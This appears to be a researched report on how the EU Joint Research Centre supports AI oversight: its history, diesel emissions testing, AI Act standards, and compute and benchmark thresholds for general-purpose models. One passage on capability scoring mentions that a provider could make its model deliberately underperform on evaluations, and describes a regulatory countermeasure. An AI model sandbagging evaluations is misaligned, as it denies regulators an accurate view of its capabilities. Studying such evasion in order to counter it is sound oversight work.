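# The EU Joint Research Centre as In-House Technical Capacity for AI Oversight

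## What the Joint Research Centre is and how it came to serve regulators

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the science service of the European Commission, the executive of the European Union. It is one of the Commission's directorates-general, or departments, with the same status as those that draft EU law on farming, transport or digital markets, but unlike them it runs laboratories. It began as a nuclear research centre under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, which created a European community for atomic energy. It now works on nearly every area of EU policy, including, since 2020, the regulation of artificial intelligence.

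The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in 2026. It places requirements on high-risk AI systems, meaning those whose use could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, and separate duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models. These models, such as large language models, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and go into many products. The AI Office, part of the Commission's digital department, enforces the rules on them. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, it can evaluate the models, demand information from their providers and impose sanctions. The JRC has none of these powers. It advises the people who write technical standards under the Act, and it helps the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and identify those that carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk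 from the most capable models.

The JRC is therefore an example of in-house technical capacity, meaning that the government body that needs the advice employs the scientists and engineers who give it, rather than hiring contractors or calling on outside experts. The JRC's work on AI is recent, but it has worked for other regulators for decades. Measuring diesel exhaust was a hard test of this arrangement.

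### Staff, money and direction

The JRC has about 2,700 employees, 70 per cent of them in research, and an annual budget of about €600 million, according to its *Highlights Report 2024* (2025). Its headquarters are in Brussels, and its scientific sites are Ispra in northern Italy, Geel in Belgium, Karlsruhe in Germany, Petten in the Netherlands and Seville in Spain. The JRC describes Ispra as the Commission's third-biggest site, after Brussels and Luxembourg. Bellan (2024) lists the directorates' seats as Seville for the economy, Petten for energy and transport, Geel for health and food, and Ispra for space, security and migration.

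Most of the JRC's money comes from three EU programmes: Horizon Europe (the general research budget), the Euratom research programme, and a fund for dismantling old nuclear installations. It earns the rest from other Commission departments and from outside clients such as companies and regional authorities. One Joint Research Centre brochure puts those earnings at about €100 million a year, while the highlights report gives about €130 million in contracts with third parties. A Commission department that wants a particular study can order it from the JRC under an "administrative arrangement", roughly a contract between two parts of the same institution. The JRC therefore often works for clients within the Commission, and those clients often have a policy to run.

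The Commission also sets the JRC's overall programme. In May 2025 it adopted the decision fixing the JRC's work for 2025 to 2027 (EU Reporter, *Commission adopts JRC work programme 2025-27*, 2025). The programme divides the research into 25 "portfolios", including one on AI and data and three on nuclear matters. *JRC Essentials* (Bellan, Bodea-Mihai and colleagues, 2025) openly states that the Commission's political guidelines drive the JRC's scientific support.

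The JRC has a Board of Governors with 39 seats, one for each EU member state and each country associated with the EU research programme. A Commission decision set it up in 1996. The Board assists and advises the director-general, so Bellan and colleagues overstate its role when they call it the JRC's main governing body. A June 2026 text from the Council of the European Union on the next research programme gives it a consultative role. In the highlights report, its members complain about cuts to the Euratom budget, inflation and a reduced capacity to invest in research infrastructure.

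Ballario, Calza and colleagues (2026) describe the JRC as both the Commission's in-house research centre and a provider of independent science. That independence is limited, because JRC researchers work for the Commission and their director-general answers to a commissioner. They can be independent of industry, of national governments and possibly of the department that ordered the study, but not of the Commission itself. In return, they work closer to lawmaking than university groups rarely can. During the negotiations on the AI Act, JRC scientists supplied analysis to the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, credited them with "essential scientific grounding". His comment appears in the JRC's own publicity, so it proves little about the quality of the work, but it does indicate that the scientists were close to the negotiations.

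### From reactors to policy support

Article 8 of the Euratom Treaty required the Commission of the new atomic community to establish a Joint Nuclear Research Centre. The centre was to carry out the research that the Commission assigned to it. It was also to ensure a uniform nuclear terminology and a standard system of measurements. The timeline in the Joint Research Centre's *60 years of JRC Nuclear Safety and Security* singles out this second duty, which seems minor beside the reactor programme but has outlasted it by decades.

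Expectations were high in 1957. None of the six founding states had a solid nuclear industry, and the Suez crisis had just interrupted their oil supplies. *Nuclear Settlers in a European Land?* (Gerlini, 2024) uses archives to trace how the Euratom Commission looked for a site for a centre of more than 3,000 people. Jules Guéron, the French chemist who directed Euratom's research, wanted to take over an existing national laboratory because building from nothing would waste time and scarce technical staff. He preferred Grenoble, but the French atomic energy commissioner broke off those talks, and the Germans would not give up Karlsruhe.

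The remaining option was Ispra, on Lake Maggiore, where Italy was still building its first nuclear centre. Italy signed the agreement in July 1959, over the objections of most of the Italian press, and handed the site over in March 1961. Guéron called the choice "faute de mieux", for want of anything better. The other governments got facilities too: a laboratory for plutonium and other heavy elements at Karlsruhe, a measurement institute at Geel and a materials-testing reactor at Petten. Guéron had worried that bargaining between states would leave the centre too diffuse, and the JRC's locations still reflect that bargaining today.

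The early centre hired fast and informally. According to the recollections that Gerlini draws on, it recruited only through personal networks, new staff had no formal contracts at first, and their average age was 25. By the end of 1961 Ispra had 960 employees, compared with the 800 planned. Many of them worked on Orgel, a reactor design they hoped would become the basis of a common European power station. Work on ESSOR, a large test reactor for the project, started at Ispra in 1963.

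It did not lead to a European power station. Governments preferred to back their own reactor programmes and industries, and by the late 1960s they could no longer agree on a long-term research programme for Euratom. The JRC still had its buildings and staff but had lost its purpose. In 1971 the Commission decided to widen the JRC's work to the environment, remote sensing and solar energy, and "Nuclear" was dropped from its name.

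Ispra's purpose remained unsettled after the change of name. Through the 1970s and into the 1980s, critics saw a large permanent workforce that had been recruited for reactor work and whose funders disagreed about what it should do next. Some of the trouble went back to the founding. Gerlini found that the researchers had regarded the choice of Ispra as political, and one former staff member recalled many years of uncertainty about their work. The last big reactor experiment planned for the site, a simulated loss-of-coolant accident called Super-SARA, was cancelled, and ESSOR shut down in 1983.

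The JRC then began to work for new users. A reform in the late 1980s reorganised it into specialised institutes and put part of its work on a customer-and-contractor basis, so that Commission departments could order research on their problems. When smuggled nuclear material began turning up in Europe after the Soviet collapse, the Karlsruhe laboratory could use its existing skills to determine the composition, age and even origin of what the police had seized. In Seville, JRC staff came to run the meetings in which governments, companies and campaigners agree on the best available techniques for limiting industrial pollution. Public authorities rely on the resulting documents when they grant permits to more than 70,000 large installations.

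In both cases, the JRC supplies a technical fact or an agreed technical text that somebody with legal authority needs, rather than doing research in the sense Guéron had in mind.

### Measuring diesel cars on the road

Car emissions strained that relationship. Before a manufacturer may sell a new model in the EU, a national authority must approve it. Until 2017, the emissions test for this approval took place entirely in a laboratory, where the car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. The Joint Research Centre (2011) acknowledged that this method produces reproducible and comparable data and gives engineers a clear target. But manufacturers also know in advance exactly how their cars will be tested. Diesel engines emit large amounts of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs. The EU had tightened its NOx limits in numbered steps from Euro 3 to Euro 5, but road traffic remained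 the most important source of NOx pollution in European cities.

The JRC responded by measuring emissions while the car was being driven, using a portable emissions measurement system (PEMS). A PEMS consists of gas analysers and a flow meter attached to the exhaust pipe, with a satellite receiver to log speed and position. Multiplying the concentration of a pollutant by the flow of exhaust gives the mass emitted each second. Dividing the total mass by the distance driven gives grams per kilometre, the unit used for the legal limits.

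Engineers were already using such equipment on lorries. In 2007 the JRC adapted it to cars and light vans, under an administrative arrangement of the kind described above. According to the Joint Research Centre report on those tests, one aim was to build up "an independent, permanent mobile emission measurement capacity at the JRC". The JRC used the first round of driving partly to work out how to mount the equipment and which routes to drive. The project illustrates the practical case for keeping scientists in house, because the study the client paid for also left the JRC able to run such tests itself.

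The main results came four years later. Weiss, Bonnel and Hummel (2011), in *Analyzing on-road emissions of light-duty vehicles with portable emission measurement systems (PEMS)*, tested 12 diesel and gasoline vehicles certified to Euro 3, 4 or 5, mostly small and midsize cars. They drove them on four routes covering city streets, country roads, hills and motorway. In a journal article on the work the same year, the team reported that the diesel vehicles emitted 0.93 grams of NOx per kilometre on average. The Euro 5 diesels, the newest of them, averaged 0.62 grams, over three times the legal limit of 0.18 grams that a Euro 5 diesel car had to meet in the laboratory test. The gasoline vehicles generally stayed within their limits.

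The sample was only twelve vehicles, and a car did not break the law by exceeding the limit on a steep road, because the limit applied to the laboratory test. But the gap was too wide and too consistent for hills to explain. JRC researchers followed up in 2012 with *Will Euro 6 reduce the NOx emissions of new diesel cars?* Its title reflected a concern that the next, stricter limit, due in 2014, might change little on the road.

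The Commission therefore knew of the problem, and it began designing a better test. In 2011 it convened a working group on "real driving emissions", made up of its own officials, JRC scientists, national authorities and carmakers, which spent the following years comparing candidate procedures. A second JRC report, in 2013, assessed their feasibility. It included a passage, which later became notorious, on how sensors in modern cars could detect the start of a laboratory test. This could enable a manufacturer to use a "defeat device", which runs the emission controls properly only during the test. EU law had banned such devices since 2007, but nobody in the Commission or the national authorities looked for one.

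Both studies compared methods of measurement, and the JRC's brief did not ask it to look for cheating by manufacturers. The Commission was interested in technical feasibility, according to *JRC 2011 and 2013 studies on methodologies to measure light-duty vehicle emissions*, a later Joint Research Centre statement that disclosed which brands the scientists had tested. A car's brand hardly matters when choosing a test procedure, but it is where an effort to catch a manufacturer would begin.

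Outside groups were meanwhile finding the same thing. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, gathered on-road data on 15 new diesel cars. The best emitted about the permitted amount of NOx and the worst more than 25 times as much (ICCT, 2014). The ICCT had also commissioned West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars in the United States with portable measuring equipment. Two of them, both Volkswagens, exceeded the American limit many times over. American regulators pressed the company for an explanation and threatened to withhold approval of its next models, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using software that recognised the test. In Europe, a committee of member states had voted for the first on-road test procedure only that May, without binding limits. Binding limits took effect for new models in September 2017, more than six years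 after the JRC's report.

A European Parliament committee of inquiry concluded in March 2017 that the Commission and the national authorities had known for over a decade about the difference between laboratory and road emissions, and that JRC research had confirmed the difference. The committee found that no authority in the EU had searched for defeat devices before September 2015. It said the Commission should have investigated the suspicious results further or asked member states to do so, and it called the failure maladministration. It also blamed member states for delaying the on-road test and neglecting their duty to police the market.

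One reading is that the in-house scientists did their job and the law was at fault, since national authorities approved the cars and the Commission had no power to test a car on sale and order its recall. But the inquiry also identified things the Commission could have done with the powers it already had. The other reading is more critical of the in-house model, because a scientist whose client is the department negotiating with the carmakers will tend to get questions about the next test procedure. West Virginia University had no better instruments than Ispra, but it was working on a different question, and regulators acted on the answer.

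The EU's remedy mainly supplied the missing powers. Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, requires the Commission to test and inspect vehicles already on the market, in the laboratory and on the road. The Commission can also order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. The JRC does the testing, and it had started to practise before the law was in place. *Joint Research Centre 2017 light-duty vehicles emissions testing* (Clairotte, 2018) describes a round of tests made after the scandal. The equipment was much the same as in 2011, but this time a bad result could lead to a case against a named company.

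### The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

For online platforms, the EU wrote the powers first. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, the Commission directly supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, such as those from how an algorithm chooses which videos to show a teenager. The Commission can inspect a company's premises, order it to provide access to its data and explain its algorithms, and fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

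To use such powers, the Commission needs people who can tell whether an explanation of an algorithm is true. It opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) in April 2023 to provide that expertise. The JRC hosts ECAT, mainly in Seville, and ECAT works alongside the officials in the digital department who run the investigations. Its staff examine the risk assessments that platforms submit, design and run technical tests of their recommendation and moderation systems, and help with inspections. They also do longer-term research on the social effects of algorithms and stay in contact with outside researchers who study the same platforms.

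The division of labour resembles the one for cars after 2018: the scientists test, and another part of the Commission decides whether to open a case. The big difference is access. Anyone with a PEMS kit and a rented car could have found what the JRC found in 2011, and others did. A recommendation system runs on the company's own servers and shows each user something different, so outside tests catch only part of its behaviour. ECAT's scientists depend on the Commission's legal powers to examine the rest. General-purpose AI models raise much the same difficulty, and ECAT already has a role in that work. The European Commission lists it alongside the member states on the AI Board, which coordinates how national authorities apply the AI Act.

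## Technical standards for high-risk AI systems

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, train the systems on suitable data, keep logs and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. It does not specify which risks to look for, how to check the data or how accurate a system must be. EU product law has worked like this since 1985, when the "New Approach" confined legislation to essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. Much of what the Act requires in practice will therefore depend on standards that the legislature does not write. The JRC has studied these standards since 2021, three years before the Act became law.

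### From request to presumption of conformity

The Commission starts the process by asking one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies for a standard. In May 2023 it asked two of them, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering), for standards to support the AI Act. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They had set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join the committee through their national standards body and work by consensus. Outsiders can comment on a draft during a public enquiry.

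The Commission then assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. From then on, a provider that follows this harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. The Commission explains in its guidance on AI standards that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system must show that it falls short. Member states and the European Parliament can still object formally after publication, and the Commission can withdraw the reference.

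### Where the JRC comes in

JRC scientists do not write the standards and have no power to approve them. The European Commission described their role in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Commission officials may attend JTC 21 as "European Counsellors", observers who explain the law but cannot vote. All seven registered counsellors came from the Commission's digital department, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. CEN and CENELEC gave JRC representatives a different status, "European Institutional Stakeholder". The Commission described that arrangement in the past tense, although a few JRC staff still had access to the committee's documents.

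JRC staff have done more as reviewers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the JRC and three units of the digital department commented on all the draft standards for the AI Act. They used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which required, among other things, wording clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests that somebody else could reproduce. The reviewers found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

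The Commission often hires outside consultants for harmonised standards, but for the AI Act it chose in-house staff. It told the Ombudsman that when it relied on consultants, standards commonly reached the end of the process with faults that led to rejection or further revision. Officials who follow the drafting can catch such faults earlier. This is the Commission's account of its own choice, and even if quality has improved, the AI standards have still run late. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission also named the JRC as a source of expertise that the AI Office can draw on for the final assessment.

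### Reading existing standards against the Act

JTC 21 could build on existing work. The international bodies ISO and IEC were already writing AI standards together, and so was the IEEE, an association of engineers. The JRC examined how much of that work would serve the Act, beginning in 2021 with the ISO/IEC standards. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, then compared eight IEEE documents, many still drafts, with the Commission's proposal for the Act.

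Soler Garrido and colleagues rated the IEEE's draft on algorithmic bias highly, partly because ISO/IEC was much further behind on the subject. The IEEE's draft on transparency also had useful material on human oversight and record-keeping. But its most demanding levels called for explanations of a system's decisions that might need experimental research methods, and they advised European standardisers to prefer mature techniques. IEEE 7000 describes how to turn ethical values into traceable product requirements. They thought it came closer to the Act's approach to risk than the ISO/IEC texts did, but it dealt mainly with design and would need to be extended to cover deployment and monitoring after sale.

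In May 2023 the JRC reviewed JTC 21's own plans. In *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) found that the international standards on the committee's list already covered part of what the Act required. The committee had planned new European standards for many of the remaining gaps, and the team suggested additions to their scope. The work consisted of close reading by people who knew both machine learning and the draft law, and it didn't require a laboratory.

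The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a short brief from October 2024, described what a usable standard would look like once the Act was final. It is organised around the ten areas in the Commission's request: risk management, data governance and quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. A standard had to cover the AI product's whole life, from first idea to use in the field. It had to contain verifiable requirements, because a document offering only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. It should also apply across sectors, take account of current techniques (including systems built on general-purpose models) and fit together with the other standards.

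Some of these criteria conflict. A requirement that covers both medical scanners and credit scoring, for example, can hardly be precise about either. To address this, the brief repeatedly recommends that the standard should specify how a provider must choose and justify its measures, without fixing the measures themselves. On accuracy, it acknowledges that a standard may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system.

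### Whose risks a standard manages

The most important finding in these studies is that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The difference starts with their definitions of risk. ISO's general standard on risk management defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on the objectives of whoever applies the standard, while Article 3 of the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company can therefore follow the ISO definition conscientiously and still decide that a risk of harm to people outside the company is acceptable.

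EVS, the Estonian standards body, gives hiring as one of its key examples of high-risk AI use. An employer using a program that scores job applications and recommends which ones to reject would list the risks to its own objectives as bad hires, missed talent, a leak of applicants' data, a discrimination lawsuit and bad press. Discrimination is on that list as a cost to weigh against the savings on recruiters. A list of risks to applicants would include harm to a woman whose years of childcare the program treats as unemployment, or to a deaf applicant whose recorded interview gets a low score. It would also include harm to a person whom every employer using the same product turns down, which no single employer has much reason to notice.

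A test designed to protect applicants would also calculate the rate of wrongful rejection for each group separately. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply, 50 of whom have a gap in their CV because of illness. The program wrongly rejects 20 of those 50 (40 per cent) and 38 of the other 950 (4 per cent). Overall it has rejected 58 good candidates, or 5.8 per cent, so it passes if the employer's target is to lose no more than a tenth of them. The separate rates would show that applicants with a gap due to illness are ten times as likely to be wrongly rejected. The provider would then have to correct the data or the model and test again. It would also have to check that human oversight works, perhaps by giving recruiters some deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they overrule.

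The two approaches overlap, since an employer that fears lawsuits may run the second test anyway. The Joint Research Centre also found clauses worth reusing in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. But a presumption of conformity is a legal benefit, and it would be odd to grant it for a test that the employer runs only when it fears being sued.

### Who wrote the advice

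The JRC presented the May 2023 analysis as independent, but three of its eight authors, Tatjana Evas, Antoine-Alexandre André and Salvatore Scalzo, appear in the acknowledgements of the IEEE report from the same year as colleagues from the Commission's digital department. Evas and André also co-authored the October 2024 brief with Thierry Boulangé, whom the same acknowledgements place in that department. A catalogue entry for the brief (Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues) lists the other four authors as JRC staff and gives no affiliation for these three. The department that prepared the Act and assesses the standards therefore seems to have co-written the scientific advice on what those standards should contain.

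The JRC also took ideas from the AI Office. Its brief cites an AI Office webinar for the statement that ISO/IEC 42001 does not match the Act's objectives, so the two bodies' agreement on this point is not independent.

This closeness probably helped the engineers in JTC 21, because they needed to know what the Commission would accept when it assessed their work. The brief carries a disclaimer that its views are the authors' own, so it was no guarantee, but it was still a good indication. The JRC's advice does not provide an outside check on whether the Commission was reading its own law correctly or had been wise to leave so much to standards.

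### Delay and the first harmonised standard

JTC 21 could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard under agreements between the European and international standards bodies. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management, citing basic differences in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. The committee instead wrote its own standard on quality management, and it is drafting another on risk management. This outcome is in line with the JRC's findings, but it is unclear how much the JRC influenced it, because the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman attributes the ruling to the Commission as a whole and the digital department held the same view.

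In October 2024 the JRC reported that the experts were struggling to agree on the content and scope of the standards, with 37 standardisation activities on the committee's list. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. The Commission revised its request that June and moved the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed. Prickett reported in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* that the two bodies then announced measures to speed up the first standard.

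In July 2026 the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the private committee writing the standards had not finished them. Job applicants therefore have to wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. Adopting the international standards would have been quicker, but providers would then have been presumed to comply with the Act for managing the wrong risks.

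The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October, by Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. JRC staff helped review the drafts in February 2025. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman came before the final assessment, so it is evidence that the JRC was available for that stage, but not that it took part.

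The standard applies in every sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard sets requirements for how AI providers define, run and maintain their quality management. The maker of the hiring program can now gain a presumption that its internal procedures comply, but not yet that its data or error rates do, because the other standards were still in development in October 2026.

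### Private bodies and fundamental rights

Some critics object to the whole arrangement because the Act leaves private organisations to decide much of what counts as discrimination, such as how large a gap in error rates an employer may tolerate between healthy and chronically ill applicants. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, took this objection to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It relied on two judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law (*James Elliott Construction*, 2016) and found an overriding public interest in access to them (*Public.Resource.Org*, 2024). The group concluded that the drafting must also meet the standards of lawmaking, and that the public should be able to see whom the experts work for, see which clients the consultants represent, and read the minutes. It also complained that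 a few large companies dominate the work.

The Commission had first answered in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), which called transparency a key principle of the standards bodies and pointed to their code of conduct. Under that code, participants who repeat what they heard in a meeting may not reveal other attendees' identities or employers without consent. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing drafts and minutes earlier would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That figure comes from a questionnaire run by one of the committee's own task groups. Outsiders have no good way to check it, because "independents" could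 include consultants with corporate clients and the membership list does not show professional affiliations.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and that the substance of the standards had been meaningfully reviewed before approval. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more open procedures and suggested several ways to do so.

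The JRC's work supports the Ombudsman's finding on review, because the Commission can only review a standard's substance if it employs people who understand it. But the JRC's advice does little to answer the objection itself. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content once the text meets the legal requirements. The JRC also expects standards to leave many thresholds to the provider, so the decision about the chronically ill applicants may pass from the legislature to a committee, and from the committee to the company selling the program. A JRC scientist can show that the error rate is ten times as high for one group, but whether twice as high would be acceptable is a political and legal judgement, which JRC scientists have no more of a mandate to make than JTC 21 does. Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" where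 standards fall short. This would at least leave the choice to a public institution, but in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so.

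## Classifying and evaluating general-purpose AI models

The AI Act leaves most thresholds for high-risk systems to standards bodies and companies, but it sets a numerical threshold for general-purpose models in the law itself. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

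According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which might, for example, make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria for this in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* include the size of the training data and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model).

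The Act does not set out a method of measurement for either route. A provider counting training compute needs to know whether to include failed experiments, or the compute another model used to generate some of the training text. High-impact capabilities are defined as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, but the Act specifies no test for them. The Commission announced that it would draw on JRC research to clarify how it would classify models.

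### The expert pool

The JRC began with an internal study involving two outside experts, soon after the Parliament and the Council agreed on the Act in December 2023. The study's 2024 report gave preliminary findings on compute, generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and concluded that more research was needed. From September 2024 to June 2025, the JRC ran a pool of 15 outside experts, working closely with the AI Office. It announced the pool's six studies in October 2025. The studies carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position, and the JRC's editors also state that the opinions are not their own.

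At Ispra, JRC engineers had themselves attached the measuring equipment to the cars. For general-purpose AI models, the JRC's scientists organised the work and edited the results, while people outside the Commission wrote the recommendations. Very few people have worked on measuring training compute, so it was probably quicker to bring some of them in than to train staff. Jaime Sevilla, for instance, co-wrote both the 2024 report and the pool's study on compute.

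### Counting the operations

That study, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describes two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model's design. A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. This gives:

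training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed of a chip × share of the peak achieved

The last factor accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data. Training runs for language models typically achieve 20 to 60 per cent of peak speed.

By the first formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. If the provider used 10,000 chips, each running at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, together they would perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. They would reach 9 × 10^24 FLOP in about 26 days, and three more days of training would take the model over the threshold.

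In practice the two methods usually give different estimates. Across 23 pairs, Erben and colleagues found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They therefore advise regulators to require both estimates and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the hardware-based estimate for the model above were 1.4 times the formula-based one, the geometric mean would be about 1.06 × 10^25 and the provider would have the extra duties.

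They would count all computation that directly updates the finished model's parameters or produces training material tailored to that model's current state. They would exclude computation spent on failed experiments or on generating synthetic data (text written by another model) that other developers could reuse, although they acknowledge that a recital of the Act lists synthetic data generation as something to include.

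### Notifying, checking and moving the line

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Erben and colleagues argue that a company knows it will meet the threshold before the main training run starts, because by then it has settled the design and committed the chips. They propose a first notice at that point, a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is final. They date the commitment inconsistently, at three to four weeks before training in the summary but between a few days and two weeks before in the detailed timetable.

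To verify a provider's figures, a regulator could compare the two estimates with each other and with the energy used. It could also ask cloud companies what they rented out, keep a map of large computing clusters, and protect whistleblowers. All of these measures have gaps. A provider that falsifies its figures consistently would pass the comparison, and Erben and colleagues treat a discrepancy as implausible only if it exceeds a factor of ten, which is the difference between 10^25 and 10^26. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where EU law is harder to enforce.

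Their boldest recommendation is to raise the compute threshold to 10^26. They think a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 would capture too many older ones. Their forecasts of how many models would have passed 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range for planning staffing.

The advisers, who were themselves temporary and from outside, also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year. They lean towards giving this job to a permanent body with in-house experts rather than to committees that meet occasionally. The AI Office does some monitoring of this kind. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November 2026 the office presented a stocktaking of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

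### Compute as a weakening proxy

The case for a compute threshold is that a regulator can apply it before a model exists. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. But Erben and colleagues warn that this relationship has weakened. Developers now put more effort into the stages after the main training run, where a small amount of compute can improve a model substantially. In one experiment they cite, further training that used about 2 per cent of the original compute raised a small model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 per cent. Models can also improve their answers by computing for longer when someone uses them, and a threshold for training compute does not count this extra compute.

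Algorithms also keep improving, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Erben and colleagues judged that training compute was still growing faster than algorithms were improving. But they were far from certain, because measuring algorithmic progress at the frontier requires prohibitively expensive experiments and breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

That uncertainty is a reason against a threshold of 10^26. If a developer reached the frontier with less compute than that, its model would fall outside the presumption, and the Commission would have to designate it individually. Erben and colleagues rely on designation to catch models below the threshold, but they had smaller models in mind, not frontier ones. Algorithmic progress also complicates one of their checks, investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, because a company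 with better algorithms would look just like one that was under-reporting.

### Scoring capabilities directly

An alternative is to test what a model can do. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, use principal component analysis to combine the results of several benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into a single score.

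The regulator starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It rescales each column by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, to make easy and hard tests comparable. It then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, so Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this sum as general capability.

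They worked through an example with more than 30 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with ten options), GPQA-diamond (questions that can take a human expert over half an hour), the hardest level of the MATH set, and HumanEval (programming tasks). With results written as fractions, the formula came out as:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

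The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. In the illustrative example, the reference model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. A model with 70 per cent on MMLU-Pro, 50 per cent on GPQA-diamond, 50 per cent on MATH and 90 per cent on HumanEval would score 1.14 and count as having high-impact capabilities. If its GPQA-diamond result were 45 per cent instead, it would score 0.97 and fall below the threshold.

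Testing could stop early for weak models. In the example, a model that scored under 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. Models that passed would go on to GPQA-diamond and MATH, and only the strongest would take the expensive tests, in which a model works as an agent on software or machine-learning tasks.

The method measures capability directly, and most developers run such benchmarks anyway. But it works only on a finished model, and benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models as scores approach the ceiling. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose retiring a benchmark when the top three models score within one percentage point of its ceiling. They suspected that HumanEval, one of the four benchmarks they used, had already stopped separating the leading models by May 2025. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. A provider could also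 make its model underperform on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage this, and they would let the regulator's result prevail if the regulator got substantially better performance from the model with the same methods.

A more basic limit is that general capability is not the same as danger. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that coding tests would be no use for assessing biological capabilities. Their score could identify models that deserve a closer look, but the regulator would still have to find out what harm people could do with those models.

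### What the Commission adopted

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, three months before the JRC released the studies. The Commission credits the JRC's expert pool with input, so the experts' advice did reach the drafters. But the studies had not been released when people answered the public consultation in April and May. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

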